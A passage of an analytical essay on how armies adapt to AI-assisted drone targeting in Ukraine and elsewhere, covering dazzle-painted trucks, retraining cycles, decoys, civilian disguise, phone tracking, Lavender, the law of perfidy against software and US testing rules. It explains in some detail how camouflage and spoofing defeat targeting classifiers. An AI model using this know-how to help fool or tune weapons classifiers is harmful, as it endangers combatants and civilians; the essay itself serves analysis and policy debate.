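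Russian bloggers linked the paint to the Hornet drone. The US company Perennial Autonomy, owned by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, builds it from polystyrene with a wingspan of about two metres. Published prices range from about $4,600 to $6,000. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months before September 2026, according to a defence source quoted in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026).

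Ukraine began using the Hornet in the spring of 2025 according to *American Hornet* (Shumlianskyi, 2026), but in the spring of 2026 according to RFE/RL. Russian units had therefore been encountering the drone for either about a year or only a few months before the stripes appeared.

### What the Hornet does by itself

Perennial Autonomy does not publish the Hornet's specifications, so Shumlianskyi relied on media reports and on Russian studies of wreckage. On his account, the work is divided between the drone and a person:

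- The drone can fly its route without constant contact with its operator.
- Software detects objects in the video and shows the operator what type each one is.
- The operator decides which object to attack.
- The drone steers itself into that object, so jamming the radio link at the last moment does little to stop it.

United24 Media also reports that the software highlights objects and an operator approves the target. Some experts suspect that the Hornet can also find and strike targets without human involvement. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology agency, told RFE/RL that strikes are "always authorized by a human". Rozouvan's source said that most Hornet strikes used AI for guidance and targeting, which is compatible with Brave1's statement if a person approved each target.

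Paint can do little once a person has chosen a truck, so it would help most while the software is still searching. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, also thinks the paint is meant for this stage. Even then, the operator may notice a truck on the video that the software has not highlighted. This is less likely if one person supervises several drones at once, as RFE/RL says the Hornet's design may allow.

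### Stripes and swirls

The earliest dated picture appears to be one of a KamAZ truck with zebra stripes, posted on 29 May. Libertad Digital's *Rusia resucita un truco de la I Guerra Mundial* (2026) reproduces it. Pictures of Ural trucks followed. The crews had painted almost every outer surface, including the wheels.

The stripes resemble the "dazzle" camouflage that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917. Dazzle made it harder for a submarine's crew to judge a ship's course and speed through a periscope. Such confusion would be little use against a drone that can watch a truck and correct its path, so the stripes would have to stop the software from recognising the truck.

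Humphreys and De Cubber think the paint could do this by making the truck look unlike the vehicles in the drone's training data. According to Vesti.bg, developers trained the Hornet on thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment. Few if any of the vehicles in that footage would have had stripes. De Cubber told RFE/RL that patterns missing from the drone's data would "certainly" affect its detector.

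Engineers could make the software recognise a wider range of vehicles, but De Cubber warned against going too far. Software trained to find military buses should not label school buses as military. Narrow training helps protect civilian vehicles, but it also makes the software easier to fool with an unusual coat of paint.

Defense Express, a Ukrainian military analysis site, considers the paint pointless. According to UNIAN's *Росіяни почали фарбувати техніку "під зебру"*, it argues that dazzle worked against optical rangefinders, while machine vision works on a different principle. This is good reason to doubt that the stripes work as dazzle, but it doesn't rebut Humphreys's point, because the paint can still make a truck look unlike the training images, whatever the painters intended.

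Defense Express makes a stronger point when it says that a drone pilot with a thermal camera might not notice the stripes, because thermal cameras detect heat and paint does not hide a warm engine. However, Shumlianskyi reports that the Hornet carries two daytime cameras and that Russian sources had noted only experimental use of a thermal one by early spring. Most Hornets therefore seem to use cameras that would show the stripes.

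On 4 June, RFE/RL reported a truck with a swirling black and white design and suggested that the patterns might already be evolving, which would fit the cycle of retraining and repainting that Humphreys described. It is more likely that different crews chose different designs, or that Russia was trying several at once. Newdick had already published pictures of both the swirls and the stripes on 1 June, only three days after the earliest dated picture of the stripes. That is too short a time for Ukraine to collect images, retrain the classifier and deploy it, and for Russia to notice and repaint.

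Trying several designs at once would still make sense for Russia. It could compare which trucks came back, and Ukraine would have more than one pattern to learn. Russian engineers probably can't compare the designs in a laboratory. They took apart a captured Hornet but did not get the software that makes it work, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia captures Hornet AI drone that Ukraine uses to cut logistics*. They would have to compute a pattern using another model or, like the Marines with their cardboard box, guess what the software had learned.

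Brave1's spokesman told RFE/RL that Russian forces are "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine is continuously adapting too, but he declined to give specifics. He later claimed in an *Economist* article, which Infobae published in Spanish in July, that Ukraine was adapting faster. Brave1 has an interest in saying so, and it gave no figures.

### No public measurement of the paint

Nobody appears to have published a test of the striped trucks against any classifier, and predictions about the paint's effect differ. De Cubber expected it to degrade a detector that had not seen it. A Russian blogger quoted in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026), another France 24 reprint, thought the paint was unlikely to affect modern drones but that this could only be confirmed in combat.

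The number of Hornets that Ukraine used over the summer, 10,000, doesn't settle the question. Ukraine may have used that many because they were finding plenty of trucks, or because it needed more drones to find the same number of trucks. Videos of destroyed trucks don't settle it either, because armed forces tend to publish their successes.

A useful measurement would compare painted and unpainted trucks on the same road. Suppose 20% of the trucks on a road are painted, but painted trucks make up only 10% of those struck. A painted truck is then less than half as likely to be struck as an unpainted one. The comparison could overstate the effect of the paint if, for example, the units that paint their trucks are more likely to drive at night.

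The closest published experiment, *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), tests other kinds of camouflage. The researchers, most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They then tested it on 303 photographs of seven of those types hidden under foliage, netting or multi-spectral covers (designed to defeat several kinds of sensor). The detector did substantially worse on the camouflaged vehicles than on uncamouflaged ones.

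This supports the general claim that a detector fails on vehicles unlike its training examples, but it is weak evidence of how many striped trucks a drone would miss. Stein and colleagues used close-up photographs taken from the ground, in which the vehicles were usually still easy to see and the hard part was telling similar types apart, such as one tank from another. A drone looking for supplies only has to recognise a military truck, but from the air. Camouflage that covers part of a vehicle also removes information, whereas stripes leave the truck's outline in view.

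### Repainting and retraining

Even without a measurement, an example with invented numbers can show which quantities determine whether refining the classifier is worthwhile. Suppose an old classifier flags 70% of trucks. A refined one flags 90% for three weeks, until the opponent repaints its trucks, and then only 40% until the operator retrains it. Retraining restores the rate to 90% for another three weeks, until the next repainting.

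If the good period lasts g weeks and retraining takes r weeks, the average hit rate over a full cycle is

(90g + 40r) / (g + r).

With three weeks at 90% and one week of retraining at 40%, the average is 77.5%. The table covers three retraining times and two assumptions about the old classifier. Under the first assumption, the opponent would never have painted its trucks if the operator had kept the old classifier. Under the second, it would have painted them anyway, and the old classifier would have dropped to 30% and stayed there.

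| Time to retrain | Average hit rate after refining | Difference if the old classifier would have stayed at 70% | Difference if paint would have cut it to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 77.5% | +7.5 points | +47.5 points |
| 2 weeks | 70% | 0 | +40 points |
| 4 weeks | 61.4% | −8.6 points | +31.4 points |

Under the first assumption, the operator gains 20 points in each good week and loses 30 in each bad one. Refining the classifier therefore helps only if retraining takes less than two-thirds of the time the opponent needs to repaint. If retraining takes four weeks, refining leaves the operator worse off.

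Under the second assumption, refining is far better at every speed in the table. With four weeks of retraining, refining does better on average if there was more than about a 21% chance that the paint would have appeared anyway.

The second assumption is more plausible in Ukraine. No public source links the stripes to a particular improvement in the Hornet's software. The stripes appeared after a large increase in strikes, and a Russian commander who is losing trucks has reason to try paint whichever version of the software found them. Russian forces had also been improvising protection for years. Newdick lists logs on trucks, metal cages on tanks and the tyres on bombers. An old classifier that flagged 70% of trucks would probably have provoked a response too, though perhaps more slowly.

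The averages also hold only if the same number of trucks drive every week. An opponent that knows its new paint works can save its largest convoys for the weeks before the classifier is retrained. If retraining takes two weeks and twice as many trucks travel in those weeks, the share of all trucks flagged falls from 70% to 61.4%, the same as if retraining took four weeks.

These swings are smaller when the drone's operator watches the video. If the operator spots half of the trucks that the software misses, hit rates of 40%, 70% and 90% become 70%, 85% and 95%. With four weeks of retraining, the refined classifier then averages 80.7%, compared with 85% for an old classifier that nobody painted trucks to fool. That loss is half as large as it was without the operator. Some of it would return if the operator had to supervise more drones.

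### How quickly Ukraine could retrain

If engineers had to wait for drones to collect the thousands of images that Humphreys thinks they would need, retraining could easily take longer than repainting. The paint would also slow the collection, because the software would highlight fewer of the painted trucks.

Stein and colleagues avoided much of the wait by using image-editing models to add camouflage to existing photographs of plain vehicles, then training the detector on both the edited and original images. This raised mean average precision by 20.1 points for foliage and 14.4 for netting. The basic version of the method needed no photographs of camouflaged vehicles. Realistic edits worked better than covering parts of each vehicle with black bars.

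The method was much less successful for multi-spectral covers, which were rare in the editing models' training data. Even after Stein and colleagues trained one of the models on 14 examples, the detector improved by only 4.4 points. Zebra stripes are presumably easier, since zebras are common in the training data of any image-editing model. An operator could generate images of striped, spotted and swirling trucks before the opponent painted any. A detector trained on these images might still miss a design that nobody had thought of, just as hardened Go programs kept failing against attacks they had not been trained on.

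How fast Ukraine retrains its targeting classifiers is unknown. Russian industry sources cited by Shumlianskyi believe the Hornet's makers use it as a test platform in combat and quickly build what they learn into the design. This suggests a short cycle, but the sources were describing the whole drone and did not say how often its software changes.

The paint may also make retraining more effective than the calculation assumes. Newdick points out that engineers could teach a drone to look for the patterns, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. The refined classifier might then flag more painted trucks than it ever did plain ones, leaving the crews who painted them worse off than if they had done nothing. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace research institute Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that training too heavily on one pattern could make the software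 flag a logo on a civilian vehicle.

Retraining can take more effort than it is worth, even when it raises the average hit rate. Newdick draws this worry from Schuyler Moore, the former US Central Command official who described the tyres on Russian bombers. Programmers might spend a lot of time on each pattern and gain very little, because another would soon replace it. Marijan sees the paint as part of a war of attrition, in which one side tries to waste the other's resources and force it to adapt.

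The price of drones gives a rough idea of what retraining might be worth. In the invented example, retraining within a week raises the average hit rate from 70% to 77.5%, so each drone finds about 11% more trucks. If extra drones found trucks at the same rate as existing ones, Ukraine could get the same increase by adding about 1,070 Hornets to the 10,000 it used in three months. At $6,000 each, they would cost about $6.4 million. There would be roughly three rounds of repainting and retraining in that time, so each round of retraining would be worth up to about $2 million. Updating the software for a whole fleet could well cost less than that, and retraining would compare even better with buying drones if the old classifier's hit rate would otherwise have fallen.

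### Decoy drones and cheaper interceptors

Russia has also attacked Ukraine's recognition systems by giving them too many objects to detect. Since 2024 it has mixed unarmed decoys into its long-range drone attacks, according to *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026). Two common types are the foam Gerbera and the wooden Parodiya. Each carries a Luneburg lens, which reflects radar waves strongly back towards their source, so the light decoy resembles an armed Shahed on radar.

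Édouard Maurin worked in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk and later founded Fog Defence, a company that develops decoys, so he has a commercial interest in showing that they work. Citing media reports, he says that decoys make up half of the drones Russia launches, but the report he links to, from the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform, gives about 40%. He says each decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western surface-to-air missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million.

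Maurin describes how Ukraine responded by building interceptors cheap enough to use on every incoming drone, armed or not. The Sting, an interceptor drone made by the Ukrainian company Wild Hornets, costs $2,500. Ukraine could also refine its recognition so that its crews fire only at armed drones.

Suppose 100 drones approach and half are decoys. The defenders need one interceptor for each drone they attack. The missile in the table costs $500,000, near the low end of Maurin's range.

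| Interceptor | Cost of attacking all 100 drones | Cost with perfect recognition | Saving from perfect recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile at $500,000 | $50 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Sting at $2,500 | $250,000 | $125,000 | $125,000 |

The cheaper interceptor reduces the value of perfect recognition by a factor of 200 and reverses the decoy's financial advantage. A decoy costs just under $10,000. If it draws a missile, Ukraine spends about 50 times as much as Russia. If it draws a Sting, Ukraine spends about a quarter as much, so it could use up to four Stings on each decoy before outspending Russia.

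Cheap interceptors also change where an operator should set a classifier's threshold. If an armed drone would do $1 million of damage, a $500,000 missile is worth firing only when the chance that the target is armed exceeds 50%. For a $2,500 interceptor, the chance only has to exceed 0.25%. Because nobody is on board the decoys, the operator can accept almost any number of false alarms to miss fewer armed drones. An operator who used a similar threshold for vehicles on a road would attack civilian traffic, however cheap the weapons were.

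Recognizing armed drones becomes valuable again when interceptors or their crews run short. If the defenders can make only 60 interceptions during the attack and choose their targets at random, they will stop 30 of the 50 armed drones on average. With perfect recognition, they could stop all 50. Buying more interceptors is therefore an alternative to refining the classifier only while the defenders have enough interceptors for every drone that looks dangerous.

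Infobae reports that some Russian drones now have dazzle patterns of their own, presumably to make it harder for Ukraine's new interceptors to identify them. Ukraine has also copied the decoys. Maurin names the Spectr, a long-range Ukrainian decoy meant to exhaust Russian air defences.

At shorter range, Ukraine can also rely less on recognition software by connecting drones to their pilots with fibre-optic cable. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, told France 24 that jamming pushed developers both towards drones that could work without a radio link and back to this older method. Jamming can't cut the cable link, so a person can keep watching the video and is unlikely to mistake a striped truck for anything else. The cable limits how far the drones can fly, so they are a poor substitute for the Hornet.

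### Dummy soldiers and false radio calls

Both armies have also used dummy soldiers. *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Russian forces have put mannequins in trenches so that Ukraine will waste ammunition on them. War on the Rocks describes footage of Russian tanks firing at mannequins in a Ukrainian trench south of Kharkiv. The tank crews were presumably aiming by eye, so the footage shows that dummies can fool people. Neither report measures how often a classifier labels a dummy as a soldier.

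Maurin's own experience also concerns people. In January 2025 his unit did not know whether Russian troops had taken a trench near Pokrovsk. He radioed for help, pretending to be inside it. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed three figures leaving a bunker to search the trench, which revealed that the Russians held it and were listening to Ukrainian radio. The call was a probe in the sense used here, and one was enough because the unit needed only a yes-or-no answer.

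Maurin proposes using similar deception against software. He expects a false signature to work best when a classifier first encounters it. After engineers train the classifier on confirmed examples, it should recognise the fake, though the decoy might still take up an analyst's time or the system's processing capacity. He calls these ideas hypotheses and says their effect on classifiers is "my proposal, not an observed result".

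If he is right, decoys lose their effectiveness over time, as refinements do. A decoy maker would have to keep changing its decoys' signatures, just as a truck crew would have to keep changing its paint. The Luneburg lens may last longer than most disguises because it reproduces the feature that the radar measures. If the two kinds of drone returned nearly identical radar echoes, retraining on those echoes would not help much. Ukraine would need a different measurement, such as close-up camera images, or an interceptor cheap enough to use on both kinds.

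## Civilians when the opponent copies their appearance

Dummies and decoy drones make something harmless look like a target. An army can also make its military vehicles look civilian. This is the most harmful adaptation for civilians, because the operator may then strike civilian vehicles too.

### Why better recognition makes civilian features worth copying

Looking civilian protects a vehicle only if the operator can recognise civilian vehicles and spares them. Suppose an army can move supplies in military trucks that carry five tonnes or in ordinary vans that carry one, and the operator strikes everything its classifier flags. A crude classifier flags 70% of trucks and 30% of vans. A truck then delivers an average of 1.5 tonnes per trip and a van 0.7, so the army uses trucks. A refined classifier flags 90% of trucks and 1% of vans. A truck now delivers an average of half a tonne and a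 van almost one tonne, so the army has reason to switch to vans.

Both parts of the refinement push the army towards vans, because the higher hit rate makes trucks less useful and the lower false alarm rate, meant to protect civilians, makes vans safer. The legal scholars Samuel White, Jonathan Kwik and Dora Velenczei describe a similar "compliance paradox" in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Lieber Institute, 2026). The more faithfully a military builds its software to recognise and respect protected people and objects, the more an unscrupulous enemy gains by imitating them.

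Fighters hid among civilians long before anyone built a classifier, though, so some opponents would use vans anyway.

Retraining can't help a classifier distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones when they look identical on camera. If 30 army vans join 200 civilian vans that look the same, any given van has a 13% chance of being military.

### A thousand vehicles on a road

Most disguises are imperfect, so the operator can still find many disguised vehicles by lowering the classifier's threshold. Suppose a road carries 50 military and 950 civilian vehicles. The classifier starts with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. The opponent then disguises its vehicles as civilian, and the hit rate falls to 40%. The operator lowers the threshold until the hit rate rises to 80%, which raises the false alarm rate to 5%.

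| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the disguise | 90% | 1% | 45 | about 10 |
| Disguise, old threshold | 40% | 1% | 20 | about 10 |
| Disguise, lower threshold | 80% | 5% | 40 | about 48 |

With the lower threshold, the classifier flags 20 more military vehicles and about 38 more civilian ones. More than half of the flagged vehicles are now civilian, compared with less than a fifth at the start, but a commander who sees only the hit rate would think the classifier was nearly repaired.

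The result depends on the mix of traffic. With 19 civilian vehicles for every military one, most flagged vehicles are civilian whenever the false alarm rate exceeds one-nineteenth of the hit rate. At a hit rate of 80%, that limit is 4.2%.

A false alarm rate of 5% is also optimistic. If the scores of disguised and civilian vehicles followed two bell curves of equal width, raising the hit rate from 40% to 80% would increase the false alarm rate from 1% to about 11%. The classifier would then flag about 104 civilian vehicles.

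The disguise puts more civilians at risk only if the operator tries to recover its hit rate. If the operator keeps the old threshold, it finds only 20 military vehicles, but the risk to civilians does not rise.

A person who checks each flag may help less here than against dazzle paint, because a real van is as convincing to an analyst as it is to the classifier. The analyst needs evidence other than appearance. Suppose analysts find out whether each flagged vehicle set out from a military depot, and this check confirms 90% of the military vehicles and 10% of the civilian ones. That would leave 36 of the 40 military vehicles and about five of the 48 civilian ones. The operator would find fewer military vehicles than before the disguise but would also strike fewer civilians, if the analysts have time for the check.

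### Swapped SIM cards

The best-known case of fighters changing their habits to escape pattern-based targeting involves mobile phones. The US National Security Agency (NSA) helped the military and the CIA find people for drone strikes by locating their phones. The journalist Jeremy Scahill explained in Democracy Now!'s *Death by Metadata* that a device on the drone imitated a phone mast. When the target's phone connected to it, the connection revealed the phone's position to within about 30 feet.

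Much of what is known comes from an anonymous man who had worked on drone strikes for the US Joint Special Operations Command. He told Scahill and Greenwald (2014), in *The NSA's Secret Role in the U.S. Assassination Program*, that some Taliban leaders knew about the tracking. At meetings they would put their SIM cards in a bag, mix them up and each leave with a different one. He also said that some suspects had as many as 16 SIM cards, according to The Independent.

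If ten members of a group mix their ten SIM cards at random, each card has a one in ten chance of returning to its owner. Even if the NSA located a card perfectly, the strike would usually hit the wrong person. As long as the cards stayed within the group, that person would be another member.

In this account, the danger to civilians came from people who did not know they were being tracked and lent their phones to friends, spouses and children. The source said that strikes then killed whoever was carrying the phone. His account supports the claims that fighters adapted and that a phone is a poor stand-in for a person, but it does not show that swapping cards shifted strikes onto civilians. No public count of people killed this way appears to exist.

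Scahill said that NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden confirmed the source's description of the programme. The White House replied that it did not select targets based on a single source of intelligence. According to Scahill, the two required sources could be phone data and a satellite image, so nobody had to confirm who was holding the phone.

Schneier points out in *Everything We Know About How the NSA Tracks People's Physical Location* that phone tracking fails if targets switch off their phones or often exchange SIM cards, but that the NSA also tracked people through their internet use.

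A strike in the Afghan province of Takhar is a better-documented mistake. US forces said they had killed Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's shadow deputy governor. Clark (2011), in *The Takhar attack*, found overwhelming evidence that they had killed Zabet Amanullah, a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. She interviewed survivors and officers of the special forces unit responsible, and Amin was found alive and interviewed in Pakistan. The military continued to insist that the two men were the same person. Clark blames a dependence on intercepted signals, especially phone records used to map insurgent networks, with almost no information from people on the ground, so errors of this kind can happen even if nobody swaps SIM cards.

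### When evasion becomes a reason for suspicion

Once an operator knows that fighters change phones, they may treat changing phones as a sign that someone is a fighter. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes Lavender, an Israeli military tool that scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Officers reportedly set the score above which a person can become a target. The software appears to identify characteristics shared by people the military already suspects, then look for them in everyone else.

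Nobody outside the military knows exactly which characteristics Lavender uses. Yossi Sariel, who led the Israeli signals intelligence unit, described a very similar "target machine" in a 2021 book. His examples of suspicious behaviour included repeatedly changing phones or addresses. But as Human Rights Watch points out, war also makes civilians change numbers and devices, and may force them to move house repeatedly. A feature that once helped identify people evading surveillance can therefore start to cause false alarms as the war goes on.

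The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the army knew Lavender made errors in about 10% of cases. According to the excerpt in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source said staff spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was male. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) relays examples of the errors, including a man who shared a name with a Hamas member and someone who had inherited a phone number.

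If the 10% is the share of marked people who were marked wrongly, it corresponds to the civilian share of flagged vehicles in the road example. The false alarm rate would be much lower, because most of Gaza's residents are civilians. Human Rights Watch could not establish when or where the military used the tool, or what other intelligence accompanied it. The reports concern identification errors and are not evidence that Hamas fighters changed their habits because of Lavender.

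### What the law requires of each side

The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, which the United States and Israel have not joined. Distinction requires each side to direct attacks only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with its military advantage. Precautions in attack include doing what is feasible to verify a target and reduce civilian harm.

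Kwik (2024) examines how these rules apply to measures that exploit the weaknesses of AI in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (*International Review of the Red Cross*). He stresses that the operator's duties do not depend on the enemy's good behaviour. An operator whose enemy disguises trucks as civilian vans must still verify its targets, so the disguise does not excuse setting the classifier's threshold at a level where most of the vehicles it flags are not military targets.

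Two former US military lawyers, Geoffrey Corn and Chris Jenks, rejected much of the criticism in Scahill and Greenwald's report on phone tracking. A reply in Just Security argued that they were too dismissive and that the law is highly relevant to strikes based on unreliable intelligence. It added that some US operations might have broken the law if the reporting was accurate.

The opponent also has duties. It may use ruses such as camouflage, decoys and false information, but it may not kill, injure or capture an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting the enemy to believe that the law protects someone or something and then betraying that belief, as when soldiers pretend to surrender and then open fire.

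A van that looks civilian and only delivers ammunition is a harder case than one that drives up to a position and opens fire. Kwik would call the delivery "simple perfidy" if the disguise feigns protected status. He considers simple perfidy undesirable because it weakens the protection of real civilians, but the treaty bans perfidy only when it is used to kill, injure or capture.

### Can anyone commit perfidy against software?

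Lawyers disagree about whether deceiving a classifier is perfidy when no human is deceived. Velenczei (2025), in *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, recounts an example from the legal scholar William Boothby in which an enemy raises a white flag in front of a weapon programmed to hold fire when it detects one, then attacks. She finds it unclear whether an autonomous system could meet the conditions for perfidy.

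In his 2024 article, Kwik preferred the view that perfidy requires deceiving a human, because a machine has no beliefs and only executes its program. The case for perfidy would be easier to make if a person cancelled a strike after the software displayed a false label.

By June 2026 he and Velenczei had joined White in arguing the opposite. Their Lieber Institute post imagines a convoy of unmanned vehicles that transmits humanitarian codes. The enemy's software classifies the convoy as medical and holds fire, and the convoy then releases armed drones that kill people. The three scholars argue that the software relied on the signal in the way that matters, because the signal led it to hold fire as the law requires. If the law allowed this, armies would have an incentive to build weapons that ignore medical signals. An older paper on cyber operations, *Internet Attacks*, had already argued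 that making enemy computers identify military targets as neutral would be perfidy.

The newer view fits the purpose of the rule better, because a forged medical signal makes genuine ones less trustworthy whether a person or a program receives it. But it is harder to reconcile with the wording, which refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something. Boothby has also suggested that AI may be harder to deceive in this way, since it feels no sympathy for a wounded enemy. But according to the post, software is vulnerable because it is consistent, so an enemy can work out exactly what makes it hold fire.

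Intent would still be difficult to prove. Suppose an army finds a paint pattern that makes a classifier label its trucks "civilian", although any human can see that they are military. The army sees only that the trucks survive, so it may not know whether the software labels them "civilian" or fails to detect them. Hiding from detection is ordinary camouflage. Kwik suggests that an army that deliberately produces a protected label is easier to accuse than one that doesn't know which label it has produced.

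Scholz and Galliott, in *AI in Weapons*, propose software that aborts a human-ordered strike if it unexpectedly detects a red cross, a protected site or a surrender. An enemy could fake these signs, but the two argue that a fake red cross is conspicuous and that the operator could check suspicious ones with the Red Cross. This may work for a hospital, which stays in one place and has an emblem. It would not help with vans, because ordinary civilians have no emblem and no organisation that could vouch for each of them.

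### When fooling a classifier is itself an attack

An opponent can also make a classifier mistake civilians for targets. In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik imagines an army that hands out turtle figurines at a market in an occupied town. Like the turtle made at MIT, the figurines look harmless to people, but the occupier's automatic guns misclassify them as rifles and shoot dozens of shoppers. He concludes that handing out the turtles was an attack on civilians, carried out through the occupier's weapons.

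Lawyers disagree more about an opponent who does not want civilians to die but can see that they probably will. For example, the opponent might make a drone swarm detect tanks everywhere so that it wastes its munitions, without caring whether they hit trees or buses. The *Oslo Manual*, a 2020 restatement of the law by a group of experts, addresses a similar question about hacking. Under the manual, a hacker who chooses the targets or intends indiscriminate strikes takes on the duties of an attacker. A hacker who only foresees indiscriminate strikes may breach a general duty of care towards civilians, but the manual implies that the weapon's owner remains the attacker.

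Boothby likewise distinguishes an attack from a "parry", in which a defender redirects violence away from its intended target without adopting the weapon as his own. On this view, someone who deflects a missile doesn't have to calculate whether the civilian harm would be excessive.

Kwik goes further than the manual and argues that foreseeing indiscriminate strikes is enough to make the opponent an attacker. People often can't see the pattern that fools a classifier, so even a careful operator may be unable to stop the strike. If the opponent had no duty to weigh the harm, nobody would protect the civilians. Kwik would still treat a countermeasure as a parry rather than an attack if its effects were too uncertain to foresee.

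The main practical objection is that investigators can rarely prove what an opponent foresaw. Kwik accepts this but thinks the technique itself can be evidence. If someone has secretly trained the enemy's software to misfire at a particular signal, the result was almost certainly deliberate. He also writes mainly for armies that want to obey the law and need to know their duties in advance.

An army that disguises its trucks as civilian vehicles is in a different position, because the disguise leads to fewer strikes. Some lawyers might still call the disguise an attack if it seriously weakened the operator's forces. But in the road example, the extra civilian vehicles are flagged only after the operator lowers its threshold. Kwik regards some harm as too remote to foresee when it depends on the other side's later decisions, such as when and where to use a weapon. By the same reasoning, the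 operator would be the attacker and responsible for strikes on the 48 civilian vehicles. The opponent would still owe civilians constant care, which limits how freely it can move military supplies among them.

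## The US requirement that autonomous weapons work against adaptive adversaries

The law of war obliges an operator to verify its targets whatever the enemy does, but it does not specify how to test the software that proposes them. Since 2012, the US Department of Defense has required tests of whether its autonomous weapons work against opponents who adapt. Testers can meet that requirement only in part, because they can test only against disguises they think of, and an opponent may use others.

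### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The requirement appears in Directive 3000.09, which covers both weapons that select their own targets and those that engage only targets a person has selected. Under the original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), testing and training "will ensure" that weapons function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries". The policy section of the reissued version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), lowers the standard by requiring the same measures to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons function against adaptive adversaries "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures".

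The newer wording is closer to what testing can achieve. Nobody can ensure that a classifier will withstand every disguise, and testers have no reason to prepare for responses no army could carry out. But someone has to decide which responses are realistic, and few engineers would have included a cardboard box before the Marines used one. The 2023 section on testing also keeps the old standard, since it still opens with the aim "to ensure" that weapons function against adaptive adversaries. Breaking Defense reported that the rewrite lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 without adding major new limits on development.

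Several other provisions of the 2023 directive bear on the contest between disguise and retraining:

- The definition of failure includes decoys, spoofing and other enemy countermeasures. A truck that gets past a classifier because of its paint therefore counts as a failure. However, the duty to minimise failures means reducing attacks on unintended targets to an acceptable level, so it is mainly about false alarms.
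- Testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms with new data. The directive gives no figure for how rapidly.
- After a weapon enters service, its owners must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.
- Three senior officials must approve most weapons that select their own targets, before formal development and again before fielding. A modified version needs fresh approval if the countermeasures expected from the enemy differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

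The senior officials do not review semi-autonomous weapons, such as a drone for which a person picks each target, or supervised weapons that defend bases and vehicles against incoming attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, includes a provision requiring the secretary to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days and explain the reasons.

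The testing rules still apply to weapons that skip the review, but not to software that is separate from any weapon. A program that screens video from an unarmed surveillance drone could therefore fall outside the directive, even if analysts use its labels to choose targets. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system.

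Testing also slows the rapid reprogramming that the directive calls for, because changes made after the first operational tests must also be tested. In the invented example of the repainted trucks, adding a week of testing to a week of retraining would cancel the improved classifier's whole gain over an old one that nobody had painted trucks to fool. An operator that skips the tests keeps the higher hit rate but may field a version that flags civilian vehicles as targets.

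Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the department applies any of this. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon.

### The revision ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. No revised text appears to have become public by autumn 2026, so it is unknown whether the update changes the clause on adaptive adversaries.

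The memorandum never mentions adaptive adversaries. It requires national security AI to be robust, meaning able to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended operating conditions. A classifier could meet that description by working in snow and dust and still fail against an enemy who searches for its weaknesses. The memorandum also calls for standard testing methods within 120 days, a test range for AI, faster adoption, and fewer barriers to deployment.

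Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worries that the department will move too fast to think through the consequences, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 revision, is less concerned because he trusts the armed forces to put reliability first. They probably have a stronger incentive to prevent misses than false alarms, because overlooking an enemy truck harms their own soldiers, while attacking the wrong truck harms civilians.

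### Bills that would put the testing duty into law

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* in June. It would require the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation to "ensure" that autonomous weapons and other military AI function as anticipated against adaptive adversaries. "Ensure" is the stricter verb from 2012, and the bill omits the phrase about realistic and practicable countermeasures.

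The Senate Armed Services Committee put largely the same language into its draft of the annual defence policy bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee also drew heavily on a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Its draft would require weapons to keep records of how they select targets, and would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Those records could reveal false alarms, but they would not include a truck that the software never noticed. The Pentagon's budget request would also cut the testing director's funding by two-thirds, which makes any duty to "ensure" performance less credible.

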